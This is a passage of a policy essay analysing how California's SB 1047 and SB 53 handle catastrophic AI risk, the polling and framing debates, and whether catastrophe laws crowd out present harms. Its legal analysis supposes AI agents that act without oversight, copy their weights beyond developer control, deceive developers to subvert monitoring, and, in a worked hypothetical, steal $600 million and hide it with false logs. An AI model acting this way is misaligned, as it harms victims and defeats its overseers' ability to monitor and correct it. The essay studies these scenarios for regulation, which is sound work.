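The supporters' motives matter more for predicting what they would ask for next. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that many opponents objected less to the bill's details than to what might follow. They feared that SB 1047 was "the first step to shutting down AI development", or that other states would copy it. Aaronson called this the only version of the tech leaders' opposition that made sense to him. On this view, the bill was cover for a larger goal, and once people who worried about catastrophe had influence over policy, they would go on to destroy the industry.

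The critics had some grounds for suspicion. Bengio and colleagues themselves called the bill an "important and reasonable first step". The Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 1047, had called for a government moratorium if companies would not pause voluntarily. It also asked the Senate committee to remove the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes and provide for outside audits. The Legislature kept the threshold but later added annual audits.

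In the May letter, however, Wiener wrote that he had personally rejected three stronger measures: licences for frontier models, automatic liability for any damage they caused, and a right for members of the public to sue. (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recommended licensing to the US Senate in 2023.) The bill also became weaker overall as the year went on, which is evidence against the idea that it was meant to prepare for a shutdown of the industry.

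Aaronson objected that the same slippery-slope argument would defeat any regulation of AI. His objection is slightly overstated, since the argument is stronger when a bill's supporters openly want more regulation. But any stricter law would have needed its own majority in both houses and a governor's signature, and critics could have fought it then.

### Did the wording work?

None of the six polls on SB 1047 compared "catastrophic" with "existential", but some of the results are still useful because the questions differed so much.

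David Binder Research read voters the supporters' examples and no argument against the bill. The opposing poll, reported in Bold Decision's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), mentioned no dangers. The firm told voters that the law could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, although few startups would ever train a $100 million model. The American Prospect attributed this poll to the Chamber of Commerce and quoted a Democratic strategist unaffiliated with the bill, who called its question "really badly biased".

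The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for stricter oversight, ran three of the others. In July, its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) presented arguments from both sides. In August, its *Poll* asked about the bill as then written. After people criticised its earlier questions, AIPI worked out the wording of a September poll with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher and prominent critic of the bill, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned the last poll, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), which asked registered voters nationwide whether Newsom should sign the bill.

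| Poll (2024) | Sample | Dangers in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 likely California voters | Financial system, power grid, biological weapons | 77% | Not reported |
| AIPI, July | California voters | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely California voters | None | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | 62% | 25% |

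Support differed by 49 points between the two most one-sided questions. The named harms may not explain the whole gap, because the questions also differed on fines, jobs and the economy. The September poll is the best guide because a supporter and a critic agreed on the wording. In a later question that presented more arguments from each side, including the opponents' view that laws should focus on current harms, 54 percent of voters agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents.

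So most Californians probably supported the bill as Wiener described it. The polls cannot show whether they would have supported it less if he had talked about extinction. To find out, a pollster would have to ask a random half of the sample a question about attacks on the grid and the other half the same question about the end of humanity.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the nearest thing to such a test. The researchers Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments were not about SB 1047, and nobody in them had to decide whether to support a law. Those who saw stories about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, and no less concerned about immediate harms. The post still advises campaigners not to open with extinction when they want the public to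 act.

### What the new language cost

Naming specific harms let people support the bill without believing that AI could cause human extinction, and it gave Wiener an answer to critics who brought up "Terminator". But once he had named pathogens and attacks on the power grid, critics could ask for proof that a model would add much to those dangers, and he had already conceded that current models added too little to matter.

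None of the named disasters had happened, so supporters sometimes pointed to harms that had. Bengio (2024) defended the bill in Fortune as "targeted and measured" and cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The example strongly supports his argument that open source is not always good, but it is hard to see how such images would have met the bill's definition of critical harm.

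Some people who feared extinction thought the bill should not have avoided the subject. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, urged people to say what they believe about the danger, even in policy work. Discussing the essay with readers, he said that SB 1047 had probably made matters worse or left them unchanged. He argued that by avoiding the subject of extinction, its drafters had implied that nobody could raise it and be taken seriously, and that annual safety reports would largely solve the problem. He would have preferred a bill openly about extinction, although he recalled thinking at the time that such a bill would be less likely to pass.

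A reader who knew people who had worked on SB 1047 replied that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and asked which opponents it would have won over. Soares had no clear answer. A bill about extinction would also have proved Lofgren right about its focus and been much harder to defend with the evidence available in 2024.

A commenter on *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a LessWrong post, made a more convincing complaint about the debate: fights over ridiculous claims had "hijacked" it, leaving little room to discuss whether the bill would reduce existential risk. Wiener's choice of examples similarly drew attention away from the question of control. The bill had clauses about AI systems acting on their own, but his letters did very little to explain or defend them.

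## Clauses on AI acting without human control

SB 1047 included a version of the scenario that critics mocked, in which an AI system does great harm with nobody directing it. It was in the bill's text from at least March 2024 until the veto, described in terms of crimes and dollar amounts, although Wiener told Lofgren that "Terminator" risks were not the focus of his bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used blunter language in June, explaining that developers would only have to be able to shut down "rogue models they themselves control".

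### A crime with no criminal

In March, the bill covered $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in a way that "would be criminal if done by a human", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The Legislature then rewrote this category several times.

| Version (2024) | What the model does | Human role | Minimum harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Anything that "would violate the Penal Code if undertaken by a human" | The model acts "autonomously" | $500 million of damage |
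| 5 June | The same, for a human with the "necessary mental state", if it causes bodily harm, theft or harm to property | The same | The same |
| 18 June (committee text) | A "serious or violent felony", for a human with the "requisite mental state" | The same | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage |
| Final | A Penal Code crime that requires "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", if it causes death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | "Limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | The same |

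The April text of SB 1047 was worded very broadly. California's Penal Code covers everything from murder to littering, so only the $500 million minimum excluded minor cases.

The committee's June version looks like a sensible way to limit the category to the worst crimes, but it excluded ordinary grand theft, however large the sum. That crime is not on California's fixed lists of serious and violent felonies, which include murder, arson, kidnapping and robbery. A program would be much more likely to take $500 million by moving it out of someone's account than by robbing a bank, so the June text probably left out the most plausible crime of this kind. The final text included theft again. It also covered a model that solicited or helped with someone else's crime, for example by paying a person to set fire to a warehouse.

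The final text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), also dropped the word "autonomously" from this category. Lawyers could have argued for years about whether a program was autonomous if a person had chosen its goal. It is easier to judge how closely someone supervised the program, because a court can look at how often a person checked its work and whether that person could have stopped it. If someone starts an agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal) on Monday and doesn't look at it again until Friday, it has had limited supervision by any ordinary standard.

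The new wording applied whether or not the model disobeyed anyone. It covered loss of control, such as a company's agent unexpectedly draining bank accounts, but it also covered criminals who set an agent to drain accounts and left it unsupervised. Lemley overlooked this second case when he objected that the bill was aimed at rogue AI.

### The missing guilty mind

Most crimes require both an act and a state of mind. A woman who drives home in a stranger's car because she mistakes it for her own has not stolen it. This requirement makes the Penal Code hard to apply to a machine, because nobody has established that a language model can intend anything in the legal sense, and a court could not easily determine whether it did.

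The spring text did not solve the problem, because it required a court to imagine a human doing what the model had done without specifying that human's state of mind. If the imagined person had no guilty intent, very little would count as a crime, and a developer's lawyers would surely have argued for that reading.

On 5 June the California Legislature dealt with this by adding that the imagined human had "the necessary mental state". A court would assume the intention and look only at the act. But this made it hard to distinguish a crime from an accident. Suppose a model that runs a warehouse misreads a temperature sensor, leaves the heating on and burns the building down. A person who did this to start a fire would be guilty of arson, so under the June wording a large enough accident like this could have counted as criminal conduct by the model. The committee's version had the same flaw,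 since arson is on the list of serious felonies.

The final text limited the category to crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, replacing an earlier instruction that courts assume a guilty mind. This removed offences that require no fault or only ordinary carelessness. Of California's two versions of vehicular manslaughter, for example, only the one with gross negligence would have qualified. The crime also had to be in the Penal Code, which leaves out many securities and drug offences.

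A court could have read this wording broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, the court would ask only whether the act matched a crime of the right type, and the warehouse fire might still count as arson. On the narrow reading, the court would ask what a jury would conclude about a person who behaved exactly as the model had. Juries regularly infer intention from behaviour. If an agent forged invoices, opened accounts under false names and moved money through them, a jury would have little doubt that a person who did the same meant to steal, but it would probably regard the warehouse fire as a mistake.

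The narrow reading seems better, because the drafters removed the phrase that supplied the required mental state. It also suits the law's purpose, since a company can test whether its model tends to deceive people and take things, but not for every accident that would have been a crime if somebody had done it deliberately.

### Incidents and escapes

The Legislature also rewrote the reporting rule for models that act on their own. The April text defined a safety incident to include a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested. Read literally, this could have covered a chatbot that kept giving unsafe advice about using ladders. In the final version, a single unrequested act was enough, but it had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm. If an agent assigned to tidy a database gave itself administrator rights on a power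 company's network, the developer would probably have had to report it to the Attorney General, even if it caused no outage. The developer would not have had to report an agent that ordered the wrong groceries.

The list of incidents also included the "escape" of a model's weights, a term the bill did not define. Since the list already included theft and inadvertent release, "escape" most naturally means that the model has copied itself somewhere without anyone stealing or accidentally releasing the weights, though a court might have read it as another word for a leak.

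Some less noticed clauses were about the same kind of danger:

- Developers had to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions, and any critical harm that resulted, back to the model. The April text had also wanted to trace them to "any user responsible", but the final text did not mention users, which makes sense if there might not be one.
- The safety protocol had to describe how the developer's tests dealt with the possibility that someone would use the model to create another dangerous covered model.
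- Before the committee's June amendments, a developer could not start training if there was an unreasonable risk that "an individual, or the covered model itself" would use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

The committee deleted the phrase about "the covered model itself" but kept the idea. The replacement prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm, which covers a model that causes harm by acting on its own as well as one that enables harm by helping an attacker.

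The committee's version of the bill applied this prohibition only to commercial and public use. The final version also covered ordinary internal use, such as having employees write the company's software with the model. This change matters particularly for loss of control, because a model could evade its developer before anyone outside the company has heard of it, whereas a terrorist needs access to a model to misuse it.

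### The kill switch

The "full shutdown" requirement caused much more public argument than any of these clauses. In her August 2024 article, Li wrote that the bill required every model above a certain threshold to include a "kill switch". She argued that people would hesitate to write code and collaborate if they feared the programs they downloaded and built on "will be deleted", and that this would devastate open-source development. She wrote that computer science students would suffer too, because they learn by studying open models. Lofgren made a similar objection the next day.

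Wiener replied in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that a developer had to be able to shut down only a model in its own possession, not other people's copies of an open model.

Wiener was right about the bill as it stood that August, but the critics' concern had a basis in the April version. That version defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". Anyone who had downloaded the model was "a person", so a developer could reasonably have feared having to build in a way to shut down copies all over the world. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff also used the critics' phrase "kill switch" to describe the duty.

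The Legislature narrowed the definition in June. The 5 June version referred to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster, and it added an exception for models distributed under certain standard licences. The California Chamber of Commerce complained, correctly, that the exception was "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". Two weeks later, the Assembly committee substituted a much shorter definition that excluded copies outside the developer's control. The committee explained that a company could put the shutdown mechanism in the hardware running the model instead of in the model itself, and promised open-source developers that their downloads would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

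The committee's drafting was still slightly careless, because it limited the duty to "derivatives controlled by a developer" but did not put the same limit on "a covered model". This probably made no difference to someone who had downloaded a model, since the definition of a derivative included an unmodified copy. The final text removed the doubt by adding "controlled by a developer" to "a covered model" as well.

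LegiScan lists no versions between 3 July and 19 August, so Li published her article several weeks after the June changes. Her objection was fair when applied to the spring text, but it was out of date by August.

Two smaller concerns had more basis. The June version let the Attorney General ask a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights, so Li's word "deleted" had some connection to the bill, although the order would have applied to whoever was responsible for the violation. The final text mentioned only injunctions in general. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down models, including downloaded ones, run by customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. This rule would not have affected a student running an open model on a university machine.

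The kill-switch dispute obscured a weakness in the compromise. If a model copied itself to a server that its developer did not control, the definition of a full shutdown did not cover that copy. The Legislature had reassured people who use open models by giving up any requirement to stop a model that had already escaped. This was probably unavoidable, since no one knew how to recall a file from strangers' computers. The shutdown duty was therefore useful only if the company noticed the trouble early. The bill also let the company decide when to use the switch, as long as it wrote down the conditions beforehand.

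### Loss of control in SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 (Chapter 138 of the 2025 statutes; Plural Policy, 2025) on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 is much more explicit about loss of control. SB 1047's opening findings referred to AI that was not "properly subject to human controls", but the only dangers they then named were weapons and cyberattacks. SB 53's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control".

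California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in destroying, damaging or taking property worth more than $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades "the control of its frontier developer or user", or, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

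SB 53 specifies a number of casualties, which improves on SB 1047's undefined "mass casualties". Its clause on crimes is narrower than SB 1047's. If someone glanced at an agent's activity once a day, that limited oversight would have met SB 1047's test, but a court might still call it meaningful, which would put the agent's conduct outside SB 53's clause. The short list of crimes also leaves out arson and vandalism, so an agent that deliberately burned down a factory would not be covered unless it had hurt someone or escaped control. SB 53 does not mention mental states, but murder and theft both require one, so it is still unclear what to assume about the machine's mental state.

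The clause on evading control does not depend on a crime, so if a model evades its developer's control and a hospital system collapses as a result, a court doesn't need to decide whether the model meant any harm. But the law does not define "evading" or "control", and evasion counts as a catastrophic risk only if there is a foreseeable risk that it will contribute to harm on the required scale.

The law separately defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

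- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

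The clause on deception sounds more like science fiction than anything in SB 1047, and it is the only one of the four that applies even if no one was harmed. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without that exclusion, companies would have had a reason not to look for deception, because they might have had to report each case they found to the state. The clause might still cover a model that deceived its developer during another kind of test.

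In other respects, SB 53's reporting rules are weaker than SB 1047's. If a model copied its weights to an outside server and injured nobody, the incident would probably have been reportable under SB 1047, as long as it raised the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53 it is reportable only if the model also deceived its developer or caused a catastrophe. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists this among the concessions to opponents. Late amendments had limited some incident categories to "those that actually result in harm".

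SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public can't see these summaries, because the law exempts them from California's public records act.

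Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not prohibit a developer from using a dangerous model. It requires a large developer to describe its approach to mitigating risks and then follow what it has written. But the developer chooses what to promise, so it can limit its obligations by promising little. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, is therefore almost right to complain that developers do not have to mitigate the risks. The Legislature did write that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it put this in the findings, where it creates no duty.

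| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 (as enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A crime by a model under "limited" human oversight | A cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with "no meaningful" oversight, or a model "evading the control" of its developer or user |
| Threshold | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from one incident |
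| Main duty | Take reasonable care, be able to shut the model down, and do not release or put to ordinary use a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
| Reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Consequence | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training compute (30 percent for a later violation), plus damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation |

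### A $600 million theft

Suppose a firm asks an AI agent to improve the return on its cash. The agent runs on its developer's servers, and its model is large enough for either law to apply. While nobody is watching, the agent breaks into customer accounts at a payment company and transfers $600 million to accounts it has opened. Nobody told it to steal, and the theft causes no physical injuries.

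Under the final text of SB 1047, this would very likely be a critical harm. The agent had limited supervision, theft is a Penal Code crime that requires intent, and $600 million is above the threshold. The developer's lawyers would have a weak argument if they claimed that the threshold covers "damage" but not stolen money, because the same clause lists "property loss" among the results that count. They would have a better argument if the police had recovered $200 million, because the bill did not explain whether to count the loss before or after recovery.

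The developer would have had 72 hours to report the incident, but would not automatically have been liable for the theft. The Attorney General would have had to show that the company had broken one of its duties, for instance by failing to take reasonable care to test how the model behaved when given unsupervised access to financial systems. If the training compute had cost $200 million, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $20 million, and the court could also have awarded damages. A company that had tested carefully and installed sensible safeguards would have had a good defence, even though a critical harm had occurred.

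The result is different under SB 53. The law covers theft without meaningful oversight, but the $600 million stolen is below its $1 billion threshold. The Attorney General could argue that the developer had foreseen a risk of a larger theft and that part of this risk had materialised. That would stretch the definition, and the more natural reading is that no catastrophic risk has materialised. The clause on loss of control does not help the Attorney General either, because nobody was killed or injured.

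So the developer might not have to tell the state. It could have to if the agent had sent it false activity logs to hide the theft. That would be deception against the developer, and a model that steals $600 million and conceals it seems to show a materially increased risk of something worse. The clause would not apply if the agent had deceived only the payment company.

A larger theft would not change the penalty much. If the agent took $1.1 billion, the developer would have to report it within 15 days. The developer would owe no penalty under SB 53 if it reported on time, told the truth and followed its own framework. If it broke a promise in the framework, it would owe at most $1 million per violation. Under both laws, the victims could still sue for negligence.

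### Why SB 53 met less resistance

Legislators wrote "loss of control" and models that deceive their developers into SB 53, even though critics had ridiculed SB 1047 for much less explicit language. SB 53 met less resistance, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. It passed the Senate 37–0, but SB 1047 had also passed its first Senate vote easily, by 32–1. The Chamber of Progress, which had complained in 2024 about "machines run amok", still opposed the new bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had opposed SB 1047, softened their position to opposing SB 53 unless it was amended. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes.

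The duties shrank as the language about AI acting without human control became more open. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no ban on release and no general duty of reasonable care. The committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and explained that amendments during 2025 had also removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns. Those amendments left evading control in the definition.

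Opponents most likely cared less about the language because they had mainly objected to what SB 1047 would make companies do, though the texts can't show this. That explanation fits a16z's long letter of August 2024, which objected to the bill's duties and not to its description of the dangers. A company has little reason to fight over the words "loss of control" if their main effect is to make it publish a document, especially if it already publishes one.

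Another possibility is that concern about loss of control had become more respectable. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier AI, and Li was one of its three leaders. ARI quotes the group's report as stating that evidence had grown both for weapons risks from novices and for "loss of control concerns". SB 53's findings cite the report, so a legislator who wanted to include loss of control could point to experts Newsom had chosen. This may well have helped persuade Newsom, but it explains the industry's behaviour less convincingly, because the trade groups that still objected had access to the same report.

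## Whether laws on catastrophe crowd out present harms

In her first letter, as published by House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren objected that SB 1047 was "largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks", and listed misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental impacts and workforce displacement. This complaint does not depend on whether AI catastrophes are possible.

The claim that SB 1047 crowded out attention to present harms could mean only that the bill did nothing about those harms, which is true. It could also mean that the Legislature spent time on the bill that it would otherwise have spent on them, or that talk of catastrophe makes the public worry less about everything else.

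### What happened to the other bills

Wiener answered in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that Congress often combines related proposals in one large bill, while California's legislature considers them separately. He could have strengthened this point by noting that California's constitution limits each statute to a single subject. A law against deepfakes also does nothing about biased hiring software, but few people would reject it for that reason.

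The omission would matter if nobody else in the Legislature was working on the other harms. Wiener wrote that the session had begun with more than 50 AI bills and that about 30 were still under consideration, and he named nine. The information below on which bills were signed comes from the list in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), published by the governor's office.

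| Bill | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1836 | Digital replicas of dead performers | Newsom signed it |
| AB 1856 | Sexual deepfakes | Not on the list, but Newsom signed SB 926, which covers similar ground |
| AB 2355 | Labels on AI-made political advertisements | Newsom signed it |
| AB 2655 | Election deepfakes on large platforms | Newsom signed it; a federal court struck it down in August 2025 |
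| AB 2839 | Distribution of deceptive election material | Newsom signed it; a federal judge blocked it in October 2024 |
| AB 2930 | Discrimination by automated decision tools | Its author withdrew it |
| AB 3211 | Labels on AI-generated content | It stalled in the Senate |
| SB 933 | AI-generated child pornography | Not on the list, but Newsom signed AB 1831 and SB 1381, which cover similar ground |
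| SB 942 | Watermarks and detection tools | Newsom signed it |

Newsom's office listed 18 signed AI bills in all, and CSET's *California's Approach to AI Governance*, from a Georgetown University research centre, gives the same total. So the Legislature was plainly able to consider SB 1047 and present harms in the same year. Newsom then vetoed the bill about catastrophe and signed most of the others, which is the reverse of what the crowding-out claim would predict. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite this outcome as evidence against the idea that fear of extinction draws political leaders away from current problems. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 1047.)

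The total of 18 laws is less impressive compared with Lofgren's list. Sexual deepfakes received the most lasting attention. Workers got little beyond protection for performers' voices and likenesses, and none of the laws dealt with AI's environmental impact or set general rules against discriminatory AI.

Courts blocked both laws on election misinformation. *California Legislative Session Roundup* (Williams, 2024) reported that a judge blocked AB 2839 on 2 October 2024 over First Amendment concerns. In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) barred enforcement of AB 2655 because it conflicted with websites' protection under Section 230. The state appealed, and the case was still before the Ninth Circuit in March 2026, when two free-speech groups filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation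 for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). SB 1047 had nothing to do with these rulings. Deepfakes were a demonstrated harm, but the laws against them restricted speech and dictated how websites must handle it, and good evidence of harm did not remove that legal problem.

### Why AB 2930 failed

Discrimination is the critics' strongest example. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 covered software that made or substantially influenced important decisions about people, in areas such as housing, jobs, credit and health care. Suppose a landlord used a program to score applicants for a flat. Under the version of the bill described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024), the developer would usually have had to assess the program for bias before its first use and every year afterwards, or the landlord would have if he had modified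 it. The landlord would have had to tell applicants about the program and explain its decisions. If his assessment had found a reasonable risk of discrimination, he could not have used the program until he had reduced that risk. Discrimination could have brought a civil penalty of $25,000 per violation.

The "science fiction" objection does not apply to the committee's example, a recruiting program at Amazon that the company's own specialists found was biased against women.

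The Assembly passed the bill 50–14. On 15 August the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment decisions only. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that the changes also exempted government bodies and removed the Attorney General's power to sue. Bauer-Kahan then dropped the bill for the year. It went to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the session ended, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024).

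The published accounts give several reasons:

- CalMatters (2024) reported that Bauer-Kahan withdrew the bill after the committee narrowed it. Two state agencies were already drafting rules expected to curb discrimination in employment, so the part that survived was the part California needed least.
- Zweifel-Keegan cites a Bloomberg report that the cuts may have been an attempt to reduce the bill's cost.
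- Legislators could not agree on a final version in time, according to Fisher Phillips' *Landmark AI Discrimination Bill Stalls Out in California*, from a law firm that represents employers.
- Nearly 100 companies opposed it, among them Blue Shield, Pfizer and the dating company Bumble.

None of these accounts lists SB 1047 as a cause. Bauer-Kahan's very similar 2023 bill, AB 331, died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Her proposal got further in 2024, when it was supposedly competing with his. Evidence from other states is mixed. Neither Colorado nor Connecticut was having a fight like the one over SB 1047, and Colorado enacted a law like AB 2930 in May 2024 while a similar bill failed in Connecticut.

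A critic could answer that the pattern continued in 2025, when the Legislature again passed a bill about catastrophe but not one about discrimination. In September, the month Newsom signed SB 53, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan postponed AB 1018, the successor to AB 2930. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) said she wanted more talks with the governor's office, while Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) put more weight on the industry's objections.

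The number of businesses affected probably explains this better than competition for legislators' time. SB 1047 would have regulated a handful of AI developers, while AB 2930 would have covered hospitals, banks, insurers and most sizeable employers, many of which already used the software and had lobbyists in Sacramento. This should still trouble anyone who wants laws to follow the evidence, because a harm that has already happened often comes from a product that somebody is already selling and will defend.

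The Legislature made some progress in 2026 by passing a narrower bill, the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill would stop employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline someone, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*. In the same session, legislators passed two bills on outside review of AI, including one by Bauer-Kahan to create a registry of AI auditors.

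### The same opponents

Wiener also replied to Lofgren that "a number of the same technology companies" opposed both SB 1047 and some or all of the bills on his list. This was true of AB 2930. CalMatters named Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents who lobbied on both bills.

Google told the Senate Judiciary Committee that discrimination was already illegal with or without AI, and that legislators should clarify existing law if it left any doubt. This is close to what a16z wrote about biological weapons and cyberattacks. A company that asks legislators to focus on present harms, and then argues that existing law already covers them, offers little alternative.

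But companies supported some of the bills. OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe backed AB 3211, the labelling bill, which failed anyway. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, while his company X challenged the election deepfake law in court. AB 2930 also had opponents outside business, including the American Civil Liberties Union's California arm and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, according to the committee's list.

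Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047 and also supported AB 2930. Gerard de Graaf, who ran the European Union's office in San Francisco, told CalMatters that SB 1047, AB 2930 and AB 3211 together would accomplish most of what the EU's AI Act set out to do. All three failed, while the bills Newsom signed mostly required labels and disclosures or extended existing crimes to cover AI. A bill's chances seem to have depended more on how much it required of companies than on whether the harms it addressed were present or future.

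### Critics outside the industry

The reply about companies does not answer critics who distrust the companies more than Wiener did. Alex Hanna was head of research at the Distributed AI Research institute, a nonprofit created by former Google AI ethics researchers. She told CalMatters that SB 1047 showed legislators were focusing too much on existential risk and too little on specific forms of discrimination. She said the bill "got the most noise for God knows what reason", and she would have preferred legislators to consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it had already led to racial discrimination.

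Her remark suggests that the crowding-out claim is stronger when it is about attention rather than committee time. A legislature can hear 30 AI bills, but journalists, famous scientists and the governor's staff will give most of their attention to one or two. If the industry fights every demanding bill, supporters need that attention to win. In 2024 a great deal of it went to a harm that had not happened, while no Turing Award winners wrote letters for people whom software had wrongly turned down for jobs and flats. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes the related complaint that, in the global debate, wealthy countries' fears of extinction leave them ignorant of "actual suffering" elsewhere.

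The number of bills Newsom signed cannot refute this argument, because the argument is about which bills get enough support to overcome strong opposition. But it assumes that the attention SB 1047 received would otherwise have gone to AB 2930, which is doubtful. Bengio and Hinton supported SB 1047 because they feared catastrophe, and there is little reason to think they would have campaigned as hard over tenant screening.

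Some supporters of AB 2930 did not see the two bills as rivals. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which had lobbied for AB 2930, told CalMatters that its failure left "gaping holes" in California's regulation, but she called the passage of SB 1047 important progress. Veena Dubal, a law professor at UC Irvine who studies technology and marginalised workers, blamed the failure on the power of technology companies. If they were right, defeating SB 1047 would not have helped AB 2930.

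### Does fear of catastrophe distract the public?

The claim about public concern is easier to test, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and all other participants across the three were American.

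The researchers randomly assigned people to groups. One group read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, and how serious they would be.

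The table compares people who read about existential risk with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by luck, so they adjusted the p-values. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| Rating | Study | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
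| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they increased it. In the third study, participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

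The exception is the 0.42-point fall in the second study, which just missed statistical significance. The crowding-out claim predicts such a fall, but it did not recur in the larger third study. The published figures imply that the third result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 points is unlikely. A small fall remains possible, since the simple average of the two estimates is still slightly negative.

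The experiments have other limits. Participants came from a paid survey panel, and balancing the samples for ideology and gender does not make them representative of the public. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following years of news coverage. Most importantly, participants could give every danger a higher score, while a governor's office has to choose which bills to negotiate over.

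Later work has not overturned the finding. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats it as evidence that talk of existential risk does not distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review contrasts the finding with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

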